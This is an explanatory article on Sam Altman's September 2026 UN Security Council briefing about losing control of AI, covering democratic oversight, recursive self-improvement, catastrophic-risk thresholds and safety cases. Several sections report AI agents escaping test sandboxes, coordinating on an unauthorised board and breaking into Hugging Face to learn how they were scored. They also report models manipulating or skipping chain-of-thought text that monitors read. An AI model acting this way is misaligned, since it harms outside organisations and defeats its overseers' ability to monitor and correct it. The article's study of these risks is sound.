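# Sam Altman's remarks to the UN Security Council on losing control of AI and democratic oversight, September 2026

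## The Security Council briefing and what Altman said there

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on artificial intelligence. He is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and some of the most capable AI models. Altman told the Council that people could lose control of the future to AI, and that governments accountable to their people must shape the most important decisions about the technology. He also said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again. Altman spoke as a guest of the Council, which has wide legal powers but has so far mostly discussed AI rather than acted on it.

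### What a briefing is and what the Council can do

The Security Council is the UN organ with the main responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members and can each veto a decision, while the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In a briefing, invited speakers inform the members about a subject, and the members then make their own statements. An open debate differs mainly in that states outside the Council also speak.

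The Council invites guests under its provisional rules of procedure. Rule 37 covers UN member states that have a stake in the matter but no seat on the Council. Rule 39 covers UN officials and anyone else the Council considers competent to inform it, and is the rule usually used for scientists and company executives. South Korea's president cited both rules when he opened the Council's AI debate a year earlier, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

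Speakers invited under Rule 39 have no vote and their statements bind nobody, so Altman's promise to slow down created no legal duty for OpenAI. He also did not have to attend, because the Council cannot compel a private person to appear. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot later wrote that he had decided to "convoquer" (summon) the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, an essay that Puel (2026) posted for the magazine Le Grand Continent. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), however, describes the executives as invited speakers.

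The Security Council has broad formal powers that it could use on AI. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, it can recommend ways to settle a dispute. Under Chapter VII, once it has found a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has also set general rules for all states. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required them to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution could require states to license AI developers or report serious AI incidents.

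The Security Council has no inspectors who could test an AI model and no office that could license one. Except for putting a firm on a sanctions list, it has to work through states, so a rule for OpenAI would in practice have to take effect through US law. A binding resolution also had no realistic chance that week. It needed nine votes and no veto, and the United States, which has a veto, told the same meeting that it opposed new global governance structures for AI, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

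The meeting appears to have produced no decision. Press accounts describe speeches but mention no vote, resolution or agreed statement, none of which a briefing requires. This fits the Council's record on AI, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* sums up as repeated debates, some statements, and warnings from the Secretary-General and outside experts. Five weeks after the meeting, Barrot called it the first step of an international regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

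### The meeting and its speakers

France held the Council's monthly presidency in September 2026. It convened the meeting for the week when world leaders come to New York for the General Assembly, and Barrot chaired it. He said the reason was a run of serious accidents that summer, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unnamed European diplomat gave a broader reason in a Reuters preview, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. The diplomat said the Council should consider whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war.

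Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, spoke first. He told the ambassadors that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, had violated their instructions in recent months. He named three threats, which were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He was also blunt about the companies whose chiefs were about to speak, saying, "The race is not a law of nature" (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He replied "They can" to the companies' statement that they would slow down if they could.

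Altman spoke second, in person. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he largely agreed with Bengio but listed only loss of control and concentration of power as main dangers, while Bengio had also included deliberate misuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, briefed the council by video link. Amodei's two dangers were misuse, with biological weapons as his example, and loss of control, the only danger that he, Altman and Bengio all named.

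In a preview of the session, Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described it as the Council's first meeting to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The organisation's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists Britain's meeting in July 2023 as the Council's first formal meeting on AI and the United States' meeting in December 2024 as the second. South Korea followed with an open debate in September 2025. Those meetings also covered weapons, disinformation and development, but speakers had already warned the Council about safety. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer, 2023) reports that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the Council in 2023 that it could not trust big technology companies to guarantee the safety of their systems, and Bengio raised the loss of human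 control in 2025.

### From July to the speech

The twelve weeks before the briefing were crowded:

- **1 July.** Altman calls in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum to set AI standards, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports.
- **Early July.** The UN prepares to open a global dialogue on AI governance, and its scientific panel publishes a report on AI's opportunities and risks. Bengio warns in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.
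- **9–13 July.** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an internal test.
- **2 September.** The Security Council holds an informal dialogue on AI.
- **14 September.** Altman names two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly", in a statement reported by Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*.
- **18 September.** OpenAI confirms that Altman will brief the Council. By then several industry leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown, warning that AI could soon improve on its own and slip beyond human control, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council next week* (2026).
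- **22 September.** OpenAI publishes a proposal on technical standards, the subject of Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). President Donald Trump tells the General Assembly that he rejects any global scheme to control AI.
- **23 September.** Altman speaks, one day before Trump is due to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments have discussed a notification system that would cover AI incidents serious enough to touch national security.

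### The terms he relied on

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as stronger ones appear. Developers *train* a model by running software on large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. They later *release* it by letting outsiders use it. Between training and release, the company runs the model internally. Things can go wrong during this period, as when agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. A safety check that applies only at release would not cover this internal use.

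*Alignment* is the work of making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. Altman treated it as a practical requirement for keeping control of powerful systems, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). Monitoring is separate from alignment and means watching what a system does so that people can step in when alignment fails.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Each generation of models could then shorten the time needed to make the next. People would have less time to test each model before its successor arrived, and already slow legislatures would fall further behind.

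### The speech in order

The most complete account of the speech is a Chinese-language article, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家 ("IT Home"). English-language reports quote particular passages.

Altman said that people had been talking about AI for years but that "it feels different in recent weeks and months". He offered the Council a choice between "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" and "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". He had made the comparison before, in a spring 2025 post that TechRadar's *ChatGPT just leveled up* tried to make sense of. In that post he predicted that AI would be more like the Renaissance, whereas he told the Council that either outcome was possible.

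Altman said that AI at its best gives people more agency in a complicated world rather than making them cogs in a machine, and that there are many things it should not automate. He said that as these systems grow more capable and autonomous, they could outpace institutions, concentrate power in a few hands, or "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". He urged particular caution about recursive self-improvement, because automating AI development could speed it up sharply.

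He then described two dangers. The first was that "We could lose control of the future to AI", as the Associated Press quoted him, if progress ran too fast for people to follow it or intervene. He said that neither the size of the benefits nor the pressure of competition justified taking too much technical risk. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past", he said, and he pledged that OpenAI would do so again. He argued that companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control, and he rejected the commonly quoted levels of catastrophic risk. The second danger was concentrated power. He said that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else, and that OpenAI had to refuse that logic even where it stood to gain.

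Altman placed OpenAI between blind optimism and doom, and gave three principles: people must remain at the centre of decisions about AI, the gains from science and growth should be "by people and for people", and the technology should empower individuals. He said OpenAI might be one of the builders but was not the main character, and that it should not steer human judgement or values. As an example of progress, he told the Council that three years earlier OpenAI's models could manage only primary-school arithmetic, and that a few weeks before the speech one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He said the purpose of such results was new knowledge that people could use to improve medicine and living standards.

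Altman then said that companies could not replace the democratic process and that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said countries would need to cooperate, as rival states had done before when faced with powerful new technologies. He asked for national and international standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks, judging safeguards and preserving human oversight, in a common form that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted fast, accurate incident reporting and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. He said the standards should not entrench established companies and should work for developers of both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. Each government would decide how to write the standards into its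 own law.

Altman conceded that OpenAI did not have all the answers. He closed by describing a choice between a future of concentrated power, opaque decisions and a technology that people experience as "something being done to them", and one in which AI works for people and they help decide its course through democratic institutions.

### How reliable the wording is

The UN normally publishes a webcast of an open Council meeting and, later, an official verbatim record, which can be used to settle disputes over wording. It also publishes machine-generated transcripts of some meetings, with a notice that they are not official records. These can contain errors. The transcript of the 2025 debate, for example, gives Yoshua Bengio's name as "Joshua Vencio".

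The quotations in circulation come from the press. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) has the longest English passages. They match Stanciuc's quotations exactly on the opening choice, the slowdown pledge and the line about San Francisco, so those sentences are probably accurate. ABC News and Open Magazine both quote Altman as saying that "Beating companies in a competitive race" is no reason for rash decisions, but that wording looks doubtful. Stanciuc's paraphrase has "Being in a competitive race", which makes better sense and agrees with the Chinese account. The two outlets most likely share the same mishearing.

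More importantly, the reports differ on whether Altman's condition applied to training or release. In ABC News's summary, Altman and Amodei were ready to slow the release of new models if they recognised a threat. Stanciuc and IT之家 both report that Altman's condition applied to training, which is a stricter commitment because it takes effect before the model exists. Xinhua's report refers to companies not "building" systems without strong evidence of safety, which is closer to training than to release. On balance, the reports support the stricter reading.

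IT之家 is the best guide to the order of the speech, but a weak one to its exact wording, because it mostly paraphrases in Chinese and any English version would be a translation of a translation. A second Chinese report, by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, needs more care because it differs from other accounts on the two dangers Altman named. The copy on the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, *奥特曼在联合国发言* (2026), lists them as losing control of AI's development and AI moving too fast for people to intervene. Other accounts treat those as a single danger and give concentrated power as the second. Altman's statement of 14 September supports the other accounts, since he named losing control of alignment and the concentration of power, as reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026).

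The reports also disagree about which levels of catastrophic risk Altman rejected:

| Account | Levels of risk |
|---|---|
| Stanciuc | 10%, 0.1% |
| IT之家 | 10%, 1%, 12%, 0.1% |
| 中国宁波网 | 10%, 0.1%, 0.01% |

All three reports give 10% and 0.1%, so those figures are safe to quote. The 12% may well be a mishearing or a translation error, since it interrupts a series that otherwise falls by factors of ten. The 1% and 0.01% are plausible, but each appears in only one report, and confirming them would require the webcast or the verbatim record.

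## Losing control of the future to AI

The first danger Altman described was the speed of AI development. English-language reports quote the headline, "We could lose control of the future to AI", but only paraphrase his explanation of it, so the closest thing to an exact definition is a Russian translation. In RIA Novosti's *Глава OpenAI предупредил о риске быстрого развития ИИ* (2026), Altman tells the Council that everything may happen so fast that people can no longer follow events or intervene when necessary. Open Magazine's English paraphrase matches this, but IT之家's Chinese version has people unable to keep up *and* unable to intervene. The difference matters a little because, with "or", people lose control once they stop understanding what is going on, even if they could still switch the machines off. Altman probably said "or", since two of the three accounts have it.

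Under this definition, people could lose control of the future without any machine rebelling, because obedient systems could change an economy or a war faster than anyone could respond. According to RIA Novosti, Altman thought the risk especially important as developers approach systems that can improve themselves and their successors.

He returned to the idea on 30 November, calling for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people became more capable. On this view, control depends on the gap between people and machines, so slowing AI progress or making people more capable would help preserve control. Researchers have no agreed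 way to measure that gap.

### Three meanings of lost control

"Losing control" can mean that institutions cannot keep up with AI, that people hand over decisions they no longer understand, or that AI systems act against their instructions. Altman's speech did not distinguish between these, although they have different causes and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The easiest problem to document is that institutions are falling behind AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries, wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, but its figures ended in May. When co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, presented the report on 1 July, she said that May "already feels like a while ago", according to the UN's automatic transcript. She cited, among other examples, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard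 for AI, on which the top score had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. Bengio, her fellow co-chair, said that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make decisions, but it often lags behind the technology. Outdated procedures are an older problem for the Security Council. After the Council's 2025 debate on AI, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams".

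Governments can still act quickly where they already have the powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return within three weeks (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). This was the kind of intervention Altman meant. It suggests that a strong state can still stop a company on its own territory, and that getting many states to agree on rules is slower.

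The starkest cases of people handing over decisions to AI come from war. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor at the University of Michigan, on a Russian drone that in August "autonomously made a targeting decision that killed three Ukrainians". They write that the drone was "seemingly" using AI, so its use of AI is not certain. If Toyama is right, the operators gave up the final choice of target when they launched the drone, and it did not defy anyone. Altman spoke of decisions that people no longer "understand or control", but the operators may have understood quite well how the drone picked its targets, even though they did not control its final choice.

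Most handovers are much more routine than this. Several internal teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because AI agents now handle much of that work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Each such step saves time and is easy to reverse at first. After some years, fewer people may know how to do the work, and a company that insisted on doing it by hand would have fallen behind its rivals. No single incident would mark the loss of control, which makes this the hardest of the three meanings to test.

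Altman has rejected full automation as a goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes a post in which he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expected people to keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing". This statement of intent leaves open what would stop competition from pushing companies to automate fully anyway.

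### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI systems acting against instructions helped bring about the Council meeting. From 9 to 13 July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the five days when it reconstructed the events, Stanciuc reports. That is an average of one every 25 seconds, too fast for a person to review them as they happen.

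METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answer keys.

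On 20 July OpenAI shut down a computing service that it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Kahn adds that evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

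At a separate event at UN headquarters that week, Bengio said that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)). All three conditions were met in July, when the agents pursued information about their scores instead of doing the test, were skilled enough to break into a real company, and escaped their sandboxes.

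The break-in is strong evidence that current systems can act against instructions, and in large numbers. It is weak evidence about people handing over decisions to AI, since OpenAI never meant to give its agents this one. It also falls well short of losing control of the future. OpenAI could still turn off the computers, as it showed on 20 July, and METR's finding on motive suggests the agents were doing something closer to cheating in an exam than seeking lasting power. The coordination is more worrying, because a developer that runs a thousand agents separately is relying on them to fail independently, and in July hundreds of agents failed together.

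Better sandboxes would address the environment, the easiest of Bengio's conditions to change, but he doubts they will be enough for long. He said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through people's defences, possibly by persuading someone to help.

### Bengio's three dangers and Altman's two

Altman left out catastrophic misuse, one of the three threats Bengio had just named to the Council. Bengio's example was misuse by terrorists, according to the text he posted as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

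Bengio had given the Council much the same list in September 2025, when misuse meant biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting. His essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) shows the reasoning behind the list. It sorts catastrophes by who ends up with the power: weak actors who cause destructive chaos, strong actors who dominate everyone else, or rogue AI systems. Altman's two dangers cover strong actors and AI systems, but not weak actors.

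None of the press accounts gives Altman's reason for leaving out misuse. In an earlier talk covered by News From The States, he described foreign adversaries using AI for harm as a threat alongside loss of control, and said that loss of control then felt very unlikely. By 14 September 2026 he was naming only the two dangers he later gave the Council, so the omission was probably deliberate.

Altman may have thought that the other two dangers already covered misuse. A government that uses the strongest model to impose its worldview is misusing that model. Pachocki argued in September that it was becoming harder to distinguish people misusing agents from agents misbehaving on their own, because models can now work alone for long periods. Altman's request for secure channels to share new vulnerabilities also makes most sense if he had attackers in mind. But neither danger includes a small group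 using AI to design a pathogen, so at best the two cover only part of misuse.

Leaving out misuse also hides a difficult trade-off. The obvious way to keep dangerous models from terrorists is to let few people have them, but that concentrates power. Sharing the models widely spreads power but makes misuse easier. Bengio's list includes both problems, so anyone who uses it has to choose between them. A speaker who names only concentrated power can call for wider access without mentioning the harm it might do.

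### The argument from self-improvement

Altman's claim that AI might move too fast for people to follow depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Without it, progress would be quick, but human researchers would still set the pace. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do a large part of the work of AI research.
2. That work makes the next generation of models arrive sooner.
3. Each generation does more of the research than the one before, so the gains compound.
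4. No bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or work that only people can do, slows the process much.
5. People's ability to check and correct the systems grows more slowly than the systems' abilities.

If all five are true, people sooner or later lose the ability to follow or to intervene. The evidence for them is uneven.

The claim that AI is doing AI research is well supported, at least by volume. In a report that it published over the first weekend of September, OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. In June the agents' total was still below the human one. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn describes the 3.1 figure as days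 of research output, but OpenAI called it "effort", which can include a whole workday that an agent spends on a dead end.

The evidence that new models are arriving faster is indirect. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI said the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also with more available computing power, so it cannot be attributed to Codex alone. More experiments also do not necessarily produce a better model sooner.

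**Compounding gains.** The best outside evidence is METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The tasks are largely software tasks, which make up much of AI research. The trend does not show that AI's own contribution is driving the growth, since developers have also been spending far more on chips over the same period. A company would also need a success rate well above one in two before it left an agent unsupervised.

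**No serious bottleneck.** This is the weakest part of the argument. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents did 80% of the research ten times as fast as people, the whole process would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only five times as fast, because people would still need the same time for their 20%. OpenAI's own figures suggest that people still do part of the work. Researchers rarely delegated high-level planning to agents, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said that computing power could become a more important constraint as others fade. But the human share is shrinking. OpenAI aims to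 have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would remove much of what now holds the process back.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published the same weekend as its report, Pachocki warned that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. The warning is striking because it comes from inside the company. He wrote that modern AI is "grown more than designed" and that people cannot assume it follows human principles by default. One of the main ways to check on a model is to read its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Kahn's summary, advanced models can now manipulate that text and sometimes finish complex tasks without producing any. "Our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing," Pachocki wrote. OpenAI's report added that the company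 does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

Self-improvement could also help the people doing the checking, because agents that speed up research on new abilities might speed up alignment research too. Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That is a little harsh, because a defender may need a stronger model if an attacker is about to have one. But the defender also has to be able to trust that model, and Pachocki's essay is largely about how that is getting harder.

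### What the Navier–Stokes result adds

Altman used mathematics to illustrate the pace of AI progress. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. People had since solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved Navier–Stokes, Stanciuc reports. By the end of November AI had also written a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as Landymore notes.

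IT之家's account of the intermediate steps is probably garbled. It reports that OpenAI's models went from primary-school arithmetic three years ago to gold-medal level in high-school competitions two years ago, and then to the level of international competitions now. The International Mathematical Olympiad is itself a competition for high-school students, so the last two steps sound like one. Even so, in about three years the models went from sums that a child can do to a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

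This is strong evidence of speed, but weaker evidence that people are losing control. A mathematical proof is unusually easy to check compared with how hard it is to find, because experts can go through it line by line and software can verify a formal version. People can therefore keep control over mathematics that they could never have produced themselves. Much AI research is harder to check. To find out whether a new training method is safe, a developer may have to train a large model and watch how it behaves, and the model may behave differently when it is being watched.

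### The case that the warning is overstated

At the Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objected that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and he opposed new global governance for AI. Borenstein and Peltz do not report him as denying the danger. He argued from AI's benefits, which he said the United States wanted to share with its allies and partners. President Trump goes further and has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. Neither of them offered the Council an argument about how AI systems behave.

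Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, even if laboratory progress is very fast. This is because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think that people can control capable systems by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access, without first giving them the right values. Applied to Altman's warning, their argument would imply that he mistakes what a model can do in a test for power over the future.

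The July break-in is evidence both for and against this view. Ordinary controls failed at a company with every reason to get them right, and the agents could reach a real target without slow adoption by society first. But this was a recognisable kind of security failure, and OpenAI responded with familiar measures such as tighter security and more monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption has arguably held up better than their confidence in containment.

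A cruder doubt is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Bengio told the Council that he understood this distrust, but that independent experts had validated the behaviour. Earlier in 2026, he told Transformer, in its article *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year and that evidence for them was now appearing. METR's investigation supports him on the break-in. Landymore complains instead that Altman worries about the speed of AI as if somebody else were building it. That criticism is fair, but Altman could still be right about the danger.

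How far the trend will go remains in dispute, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The 3.1 agent-workdays, the rate of human interventions and the number of experiments are all OpenAI's own figures about its own staff. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that AI companies disclose their progress towards self-improvement. Until there is one, outsiders can measure how capable the released models are, as METR does, but they have to rely on a developer's own account of how much of its research the models are doing.

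## No acceptable level of catastrophic risk

Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, he also said that developers should hold off training a model until they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can control it. Stanciuc, writing on the day of the speech, reports only a "strong case". The word "extremely" comes from the EconoTimes article, published six weeks later.

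Zero tolerance alone gives developers no procedure to follow, because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. Requiring a strong case for safety gives them one, but how useful it is depends on how good a case anyone can make today.

### What zero could mean

Taken literally, the claim that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable would bar OpenAI from training another frontier model, because any new one carries some chance of disaster, however small. Even if OpenAI stopped, the risk would not fall to zero, because its rivals would continue. Altman cannot have meant the claim literally while running a company that trains frontier models. EconoTimes also reports him saying that commercial rivalry does not excuse *excessive* technological risk, which implies that he accepts some risk.

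The claim makes more sense as a burden of proof, with developers having to show that a model is safe before training it, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. The difference matters most when evidence is thin, because a developer who knew very little could meet an ordinary limit of, say, 0.1% by guessing low, but would have reason to wait if it had to prove safety. This reading also explains why Altman dismissed the percentages. Nobody worked out the 10% or the 0.1% from a record of past failures, so anyone debating which of them is tolerable is assuming knowledge that no one has.

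Even if a case makes its reviewers 99.9% sure of safety, there is still a 0.1% chance of disaster, which is one of the figures Altman rejected. Either "extremely strong" means stronger than that, or he accepts some risk. He does not give a number in any of the press accounts.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) took a more relaxed view. It presented cybersecurity as a model for AI because the field had not eliminated risk but had "reduced it to a level society could live with".

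The definition of catastrophe also matters, and Altman did not give the Council one, as far as the reports show. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law on frontier AI. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. People who argue over a 10% or 0.1% risk usually mean human extinction or something close to it, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as that threshold. Many people would support zero tolerance for extinction, but applying it to any accident that kills 51 people would be stricter than the rules for airliners.

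### What 0.1% amounts to

If the catastrophe is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of it comes to

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths.

That expected number of deaths is nearly the population of New York City. It is an average over many imagined repeats. In reality, either nobody or everybody would die, but the figure shows why a risk that sounds negligible is not.

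Small risks also accumulate. If each step in AI development carries a chance *p* of catastrophe, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1% and 50 steps, this gives about 4.9%. A step might be one large training run, and several companies that each train a few large models a year would reach 50 steps fairly quickly.

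| Risk per step | Expected deaths from one step | Chance of catastrophe within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 99.5% |
| 1% | 80 million | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.5% |

The 4.9% total assumes that the risks at each step are independent. If the danger instead depended on a single question, such as whether one widely used training method works, all 50 steps would succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 0.1%. The calculation also holds the risk constant, although later models will be more capable and may be more dangerous. The 4.9% therefore illustrates how risks build up and is not a forecast.

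A supporter of faster development could object that waiting kills people too. Around 60 million people die each year, and if AI-driven medicine saved 8 million of them, that would offset the expected deaths from a single 0.1% risk of extinction. Two decent replies are that the people at risk never agreed to the bet, and that extinction would also prevent every later generation, which the 8 million leaves out. Still, the objection defeats the literal claim that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, since a rule that ignores all benefits would forbid too much. Developers would still have to show how large the risk is, because nobody can weigh the benefits against it until they do.

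### What aviation and nuclear regulators tolerate

Regulators of dangerous industries accept some risk, but very little. US and European rules for large passenger aircraft require any failure that would destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one chance in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault could cause such a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core, an accident that may well kill nobody outside the plant.

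In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. A company that took one 0.1% risk a year would be at five times that limit, even if only 50 lives were at stake. If the tolerable risk shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion would be about one in 800 billion a year. No regulator extends the rule that far, but Altman's refusal to accept a 0.1% risk seems fairly conventional by the standards of industrial safety.

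Aviation differs from AI mainly in that engineers can arrive at such tiny numbers by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the results, without test-flying an aircraft for a billion hours. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI developers have no comparable failure rates. They also cannot assume that their systems fail independently, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack in July.

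OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and still called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. He argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", and he blamed the culture of sprinting from launch to launch more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

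### How a safety case works

The "strong case" Altman asked for resembles what engineers call a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "staff can stop this model at any point during training". An argument then breaks the claim into smaller ones that together support it, each of which needs evidence, such as test results or monitoring records. Reviewers who did not write the case then look for gaps.

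Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a good example. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four other claims support Claim 3, drawing among other things on experience with earlier models and on deliberately hostile training experiments. If Claim 3 is wrong, Anthropic says only, in Claim 6, that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The argument therefore depends heavily on Claim 3. The report also lists its limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

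Safety cases do not fit a literal reading of zero risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide what is unacceptable before the argument can begin. However, it applies safety cases to development, including training, as well as deployment.

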